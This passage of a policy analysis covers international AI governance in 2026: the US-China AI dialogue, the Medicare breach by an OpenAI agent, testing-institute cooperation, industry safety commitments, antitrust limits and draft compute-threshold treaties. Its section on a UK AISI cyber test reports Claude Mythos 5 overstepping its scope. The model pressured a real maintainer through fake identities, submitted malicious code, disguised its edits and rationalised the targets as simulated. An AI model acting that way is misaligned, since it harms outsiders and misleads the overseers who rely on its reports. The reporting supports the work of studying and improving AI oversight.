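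Both governments announced the results after the visit of 23 to 25 September. In the White House fact sheet that Stan quotes, the two countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November 2026, and agree on a communication channel for incidents. China's official list, which the state broadcaster CCTV published as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), contains the same commitments in the seventh of its eight points. The list also includes an agreement between the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

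According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, so the channel presumably covers the models that companies run today.

Neither announcement defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. In mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The hotline memorandum specified the teleprinters, but it did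 not define an emergency either.

Someone on the Chinese negotiating side seems to have seen the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, cites a person involved in the talks who said that time had been short and that the November dialogue was meant to take up specific questions. The commentary suggests that the two sides first define major risks and serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and how to deal with a failure to report. An agreed consequence for failing to report would go further than the 1986 convention, but the commentary is not a published Chinese negotiating position.

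The two governments also disagree about what the dialogue might become. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether China had moved towards the narrower American approach, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for AI governance and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A private channel between the two governments fits Kratsios's view better, but it would not help a third country harmed by an American or Chinese model.

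### The Shenzhen summit

Before the leaders met again, Bessent expected them to advance the dialogue and exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

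Rivals can keep a hotline open during an arms race, so the new restrictions are compatible with the channel, but they may discourage candour. A full incident report would identify the system involved and perhaps where it ran. If a Chinese developer had an accident on chips it was not supposed to use, the report could give Washington evidence of an export violation. The two governments could agree not to use incident reports for enforcement, but American officials would probably find that hard to accept.

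Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the Chinese government's account, says Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump listed superintelligence among the fields for cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but the account mentions neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant.

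Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. The Chinese account includes the general principle of human control but not this military commitment. Neither side had explained how the understanding would work by 28 November, when *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on it.

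It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The leaders did discuss AI, and either government could count that conversation as the exchange. But Bessent's remarks after the trip, as Reuters reported them, did not mention a separate session of the dialogue. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published a commentary, Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a caption that still described the next round as set for November. As of early December, neither government had publicly confirmed that the round had happened or that the channel was working.

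### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay was between 63 days (from the end of June to the start of September) and 121 days (from the start of June to the end of September). California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Even the shortest delay was about four times California's limit and 21 times New York's. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because these deadlines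 run from when the developer discovers an incident, which may be well after it happens.

The two laws also probably did not require a report. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not in force in June. SB 53 was in force, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A breach with minor effects probably falls outside this definition, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have reported to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to alert the Australian government.

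No AI treaty required the US government to tell Australia about the breach either. Both countries belong to the Convention on Cybercrime, but its Article 26 only permits a government to volunteer information from its own investigations. A lawyer could try to argue for a duty to warn from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned ships about mines in its waters. That duty depended on Albania's knowledge of the minefield, so Australia would have to show that the US government, and not just OpenAI, knew about the breach.

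Australia's data breach notification scheme places the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, with no equivalent duty on an outsider whose agent gains access. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay, wherever the developer is based. An American company therefore reports directly to the Commission, and the US government does not need to forward the report. Australia could pass a similar law without waiting for a treaty, but its smaller market would give it less leverage over American companies.

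## How AI companies take part

Most governments, including Australia's, have no frontier developer based on their territory, so they learn about the most capable models largely from what foreign companies disclose. A body that oversaw frontier AI would need companies to provide access to models for testing, information about training and incidents, help with technical standards, and access to chips and data centres. Companies now provide some of this voluntarily, some under contract and some because a law requires it.

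### What companies contribute

Developers can give testers different levels of access to a model. A tester may only be able to send questions to the finished product, as any customer can. A developer can also share an early version, or switch off the filters that block dangerous requests so that the tester sees what the model itself can do. In Britain all of this is voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models but cannot compel a company to share one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). UK AISI has tested three Anthropic models, including a version of Opus 4.5 that had not yet been released, for signs of misbehaviour in simulated scenarios. The American framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’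 hacking powers*). The main exception to this voluntary approach is the European Commission's power to evaluate models on the EU market.

Some outside reviewers get access by contract. In four cybersecurity evaluations, a faulty setup connected Claude models to the open internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, transcripts and access to staff for eight weeks. A contract like this can give reviewers more access than a statute would, but a company can decline to sign another.

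Reporting incidents is becoming compulsory for AI developers, at least to their own governments. California and the EU already require some reports. In October 2026 a White House task force declared that all AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, after an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, adds that officials processed none of the applications and that the task force named no penalty for companies that fail to report. Some routine disclosure about risk management is also compulsory. California makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, while the OECD questionnaire remains voluntary.

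Companies can mostly choose whether to help with technical standards. UK AISI wants to work with them on best practice that could later feed into formal standards, but it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements. Voluntary texts can still gain legal weight. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice, and it must then give the Commission a safety framework that meets set criteria.

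Secure hardware features and inspectors' access to data centres exist mainly in proposals. Chip makers would have to build the features into their products, and data centre owners would have to let inspectors in. A government can impose such conditions on companies under its own jurisdiction, but no treaty imposes them yet. Inspectors might see confidential work belonging to a data centre's customers.

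### The network of testing institutes

Several governments have set up institutes like Britain's, and in November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety" and describes the network fairly accurately, since its members' joint work is mostly on how to measure what models do.

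The institutes have run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts absent from a text it was given. Small differences in how the institutes set up a test changed the results. An international limit based on test scores would have the same problem, because two honest laboratories could disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

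In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested two models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. Participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five kinds of harm, including violent crime and breaches of privacy. Human reviewers and an AI model both graded the answers. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader's reliability also varied by language. The third exercise tested agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading the work on cybersecurity. The participants focused on the difficulties of testing agents and gave little weight to the scores.

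The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would give an unreleased model to ten governments at once. The American and British institutes came closer to that kind of access in late 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. The model solved 45% of the 40 public cybersecurity challenges that the American institute used, compared with 35% for the best model in the comparison.

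Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argued in a companion piece that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as data on biological weapons or techniques that defeat a model's safeguards. This is sensible, but another government would need some of those details to check a worrying result itself.

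The network's guidance is not binding, and it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or order a developer to fix problems found in testing. Its members also continue to represent their own countries' interests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, promised that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

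### The test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, went wrong. The institute published an unusually full account, which shows in some detail what happens when a government body examines a foreign company's model.

In the test, an agent had to break into a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, and find a protected piece of data. To compare an existing range with a new one, the testers ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. The testers gave the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Both choices were standard practice at the institute.

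On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, and had stopped every run within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

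In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained the open-source project and created fake identities to pressure one of them to approve its code. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files to real people and left public messages offering help to other agents on the same task. Later agents used the accounts it left behind. A human maintainer refused the code. The institute found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

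The testers were partly at fault. In several runs, an error in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the permitted scope. The testers had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch evaluations as they ran. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the setup cannot fully explain the behavior.

A follow-up by the institute's researchers is more troubling for oversight based on tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less prominently. The researchers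 therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model has written that none of it is real.

The institute handled the aftermath better than the test. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, and published its report on 4 August, seven days after the discovery. It paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and revised its test designs. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic examined the transcripts separately. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. An international testing body would need similar containment. It would also need agreement on who pays if a foreign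 company's model, while under a government's control, harms someone in a third country, which this case left unresolved.

### How Britain lost and regained access

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had not submitted the model to UK AISI beforehand, although it had given similar American organisations access. UK AISI had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), it wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before companies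 shared them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation, "because they're American companies".

The administration reversed itself in October, after an interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri put at 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. Britain had no legal right to the models, so it could do little but ask for access back. An agreement with companies alone has the same weakness, since the companies' home government can override it with a request. A foreign tester would have firmer access under an agreement with the US government, especially one that limited how long the American review could take.

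### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Companies have also tried to organise among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance and funds research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. It is an industry association, so membership is voluntary and governments have no say in its decisions.

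The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, went further because they included a promise to halt work that was too risky. The companies also promised to assess risks throughout a model's life and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

By late 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, so several signatories had not kept even the promise that was easiest to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part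 of the shortfall cannot be explained by the field being new.

The details relate directly to the Seoul promises. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some later versions weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

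These scores measure documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and took their criteria from earlier work that shares an author with the study. Different criteria could produce a different ranking. But the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reached a similar conclusion in its AI Safety Index of summer 2025, which looked at conduct as well as documents. None of the seven companies it graded got more than a D for planning against existential risk.

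The record for 2026 is mixed. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in November, when more than a thousand people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). That is roughly what the Seoul text calls for, but OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests itself. California's SB 53 adds some outside pressure, with fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and a vaguely worded framework is harder to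 violate.

### Antitrust limits on agreements

Companies that are reluctant to pause alone could agree to pause together, but US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually find a plain agreement to limit output illegal without weighing its benefits. Good intentions are a weak defence; in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by a society of engineers that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

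On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). The subscribers will have a difficult case if their only evidence is public statements, because competitors can hold the same opinion without agreeing to anything, and US law gives companies considerable freedom to lobby the government together. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, and cautious company lawyers may well advise against further meetings with competitors.

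Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Altman is right about much of the work, since a company can publish its test results or strengthen its own safeguards without asking anyone. The waiver matters more for a joint limit on training, which is much closer to what antitrust law prohibits.

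Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). With guidance, companies would know which exchanges of information the authorities consider harmless. But private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers could still sue, and neither guidance nor a US waiver would bind competition authorities in Europe or Asia. If governments set a common limit by treaty and put it into domestic law, companies would not have to agree on it with one another.

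### Private certification

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, suggests a smaller way around the antitrust problem in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A private body could pass safety information between competitors that would take a legal risk by exchanging it directly. This would be a side benefit of a larger, voluntary scheme in which a government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. The certifier would check that a developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would get protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm caused by customers who misused its models.

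Ball's case rests largely on how fast AI changes. Developers update models almost weekly, and new training methods have already made some legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics obsolete. He therefore prefers oversight of the whole company, including models it uses only internally. He doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough and wants certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Because competition could also reward the most lenient certifier, Ball includes safeguards against this.

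Critics can reply that a certifier lacks public authority. It has no power over a developer that declines to join, and the most reckless developer has the least reason to accept a stricter standard. People harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified model would lose a possible claim against its developer without having had a say in the arrangement. Government authorisation addresses part of this objection, but only for the country that gives it. A certificate authorised in Washington would not entitle Australia or China to see the evidence behind it.

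Lawmakers can require AI companies to take part in oversight and still rely on private experts to carry it out. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a British variant, in which UK AISI would help set requirements for testing firms and the national accreditation service would certify those that met them. A treaty could divide the work similarly if its parties agreed to recognise each other's auditors, although a government that distrusted a rival's auditors would still want its own inspectors.

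### Seats for companies

Companies could also have seats on the oversight body. Their engineers know how a training run works, what a test can miss and which proposed rules are technically impossible. They often learn of a problem months before any official does, and a body that had to request every fact from them would be slow. Some international arrangements already give industry a formal place. In the International Labour Organization, each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, who vote individually. Under the Montreal Protocol, industry experts serve on the panels that assess substitute chemicals, but governments set the limits.

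Companies with seats on an oversight body could shape decisions in which they have a financial interest. A developer could argue for thresholds set just above its own next model, or for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Regulators may also come to share the outlook of the companies they deal with every day, a process known as capture. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation found that conflicts of interest had weakened oversight. Company seats would also give the United States more influence over an international body, because the strongest developers are based there. China would presumably want either seats for its own companies or no company seats at all.

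Governments can get some of the expertise without giving companies a vote. UK AISI has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It still could not test Mythos 5.1 before release, because Anthropic had not provided the model. Expertise is therefore a better argument for giving companies an advisory role than a vote on the rules, provided they also have a legal duty to provide models and answer questions.

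## What the draft treaties would restrict

If companies were legally required to hand over models and answer questions, an oversight body would know what they were doing, but governments would still have to agree on what companies may not do. They have not begun to negotiate that. Researchers wrote the four draft treaties discussed here, which have no legal force. The drafts differ mainly in whether a restriction is triggered by the size of a training run, the outcome of an audit or a country's failure to regulate its developers.

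### Bans above a fixed amount of computation

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and want nobody to build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. Their draft sorts training runs by size:

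- **Above 10^24 FLOP.** Governments prohibit the run.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP.** The developer reports the run in advance, opens its code and data to supervised review, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It may use only training methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP.** The developer needs no approval.

A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so no government can recall them, but a treaty can still forbid making them much stronger.

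The draft also limits hardware. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be kept in a monitored facility. Private owners keep their chips and large data centres stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger centre and use it remotely. Companies may still run existing models, and factories may still make chips if inspectors can track the chips. The treaty's technical body could authorise larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

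Nobody can prove in advance that a training run would produce superintelligence, and a developer could always deny that this was the aim. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits has that aim, so an inspector only needs to establish how large the run was.

Two years earlier, Miotti (2023) had proposed a ban at the same threshold in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, but his ban covers much more. It forbids developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Read literally, it would require companies to switch off every existing model above that threshold, while Scher and colleagues would let them keep running those models. This would have affected very few products in 2023, but by mid-2025 it would have covered those 50 to 100 models.

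The two drafts also count operations differently. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rule for converting the 16-bit and 8-bit operations that developers now mostly use. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. Without such a rule, two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a training run had exceeded a compute threshold.

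Miotti would also regulate everything between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, where developers would have to show safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. The lower limit is so low that, by Belfield's figures, it would cover GPT-2, a 2019 model that took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and could barely stay coherent for a few paragraphs. Miotti would ban human-level AI and other "highly dangerous" systems at any amount of computation. The draft describes human-level AI as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks but includes no test for when a model has reached it, so this ban would be much harder to apply than the numerical one.

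### Audits that can lead to a pause

Under the conditional treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test models above a compute threshold at intervals during their development, with access to their inner workings as well as their answers. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. The treaty would not ban any training run in advance, but if the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that development paused.

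The proposal gives no figure for the threshold and leaves the institutes to set and revise it. A number is hard to agree on, as the earlier proposals it reviews show: their lowest thresholds for regulation range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce dangerous abilities, and they choose a low number because they think setting it too high could be fatal.

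A threshold that only triggers an audit does less harm when it is wrong, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it loses some time and money but can still go ahead. The audit then has to identify which models are dangerous, and the review acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make tests of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive. It cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon.

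Inconclusive results would therefore be common, and the proposal is unclear about what should happen after them. It says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The next sentence requires a pause if the institutes determine that a model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on them. After inconclusive tests, the first rule would stop the model and the second would let it continue. Negotiators would probably spend more time on this conflict than on the threshold.

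### Chips for countries that regulate

Belfield would make access to chips depend on domestic regulation. His International AI Agency would have two jobs, like the IAEA. It would set and monitor safety standards for frontier AI and help countries share in the benefits. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. A country that failed could qualify later by improving its rules.

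The agreement is modeled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards. Belfield thinks chips suit similar restrictions because they go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. The agreement would leave nearly all trade in electronics unrestricted. He estimates that it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

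Under Belfield's proposal, a developer would report a frontier training run to its government and assess the risks before starting. Regulators might later require approval before training and again before release, but the proposal would not ban any run because of its size. The threshold he describes for this extra scrutiny was 10^26 FLOP in 2024, a hundred times the level at which the two bans begin.

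He also expects the threshold to rise, so that it still covers only a few of the largest systems. Miotti and Scher et al. expect their thresholds to fall, because as methods improve, systems need less computation to be equally dangerous. A rising threshold keeps the burden on industry small, but it stops covering abilities that were once at the frontier when smaller systems can match them. That is dangerous unless society has learned to live with those abilities by then.

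| Draft | What it restricts | Threshold | What remains allowed | What triggers a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training, chip clusters and some research | 10^22 FLOP for approval; 10^24 for the ban; 16 H100-equivalents for monitoring | Existing models, small runs, approved medium runs, specialised AI | Size of the run or cluster, or the type of research |
| Miotti | Development, possession and use of models | 10^21 FLOP for regulation; 10^24 for the ban | Models below 10^24 FLOP, with safeguards from 10^21 | Computation used, human-level ability or high danger |
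| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Development of models that fail an audit | Set by AI safety institutes | Any model whose risks the institutes accept | Finding of unacceptable risk |
| Belfield | Exports of advanced AI chips | Domestic rules, around 10^26 FLOP in 2024 | Frontier training under certified regulation | A country's failure to comply |

### Why sixteen chips

The hardware limit in the first draft makes sense only beside its limits on training. If a training run gets half of an H100's 10^15 operations per second, 16 chips manage

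16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

The time they need to reach each threshold is the threshold divided by that speed:

10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

Scher and colleagues get half these times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit calculation, which an H100 does twice as fast. On either assumption, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could within weeks reach the level that requires approval, but would need years to reach the banned level. A limit of 160 chips would cut the four years to less than five months, a normal length for a large training run.

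Setting the limit much below 16 H100s would create other problems. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual owns that many, and a hobbyist would not break the rule by accident. Smaller clusters are also harder for governments to find, and Scher and colleagues already expect trouble locating groups of fewer than 100 chips. They describe their numbers as guesses and say the limit might have to drop to eight.

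At the same speed, an unmonitored cluster of sixteen chips would take 145 days, or about 72 with 8-bit calculation, to reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft's ceiling for further training of existing models. The hardware limit is therefore a much weaker safeguard against improvements to an old model than against the training of a large new one. To prevent such improvements, the treaty would depend more on the law and on people reporting violations.

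### What better algorithms do to the limits

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year, which the calculations above ignore. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three annually. If that rate continued under a treaty, abilities that first took 10^24 FLOP would take 10^24 ÷ 3^t after t years. The table applies this to the 16-chip cluster, and its last column gives the hardware limit that would keep the original four-year delay.

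| Years of progress | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s | Limit that keeps the four-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months | 5.3 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 161 days | 1.8 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days | 0.6 chips |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days | 0.2 chips |

After little more than four years, a run that the treaty banned at the start would need so little computation that it would require no approval. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but by the third year they would be regulating single chips, and after that ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

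The factor of three is an average, and progress can be much less regular. By one estimate, a single invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

OpenAI's own record is newer evidence on this point. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures on how well the company's models predict text before the later stages of training. He is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average surprise of a model at each next word fragment in a text it has not seen:

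log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N fragments,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, 7.1 times as fast.

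This pace is a problem for any treaty that is reviewed infrequently. Miotti's draft calls for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Delegates who set a threshold in January 2026 would not have had to review it again until January 2027. By then, progress at the new rate would have equalled about six or seven years of progress at the old one.

The record is weaker evidence that compute thresholds fail, because a larger training run can improve a model's predictions, as can a better method. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers the undramatic explanation that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and scaled up quickly. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives more weight to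 efficiency and calls it a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

A ban on large training runs would have stopped the scaling up that gw describes, but not the research. OpenAI's main models have exceeded the compute limits in both drafts since at least GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Belfield's figures. A chart of loss against release dates doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a run small enough to be legal, which is what matters for a treaty. The threefold estimate is still the better basis for planning, though the 2026 figures are a reason not to rely on a smooth curve.

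Pachocki wants developers to use log-perplexity as a common measure in shared safety standards. A treaty could use the same measure to limit how well a model predicts text, which would automatically account for better algorithms. The parties would first need a common test text that no developer had trained on, since OpenAI used its own code. A prediction limit would also miss some gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal prediction scores but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that limiting only the first stage would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.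 Scher and colleagues avoid this gap by counting reinforcement learning as training.

### Limits on research

Because falling thresholds would eventually reach household computers, Scher and colleagues also want to slow the progress that makes them fall. Their draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
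- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

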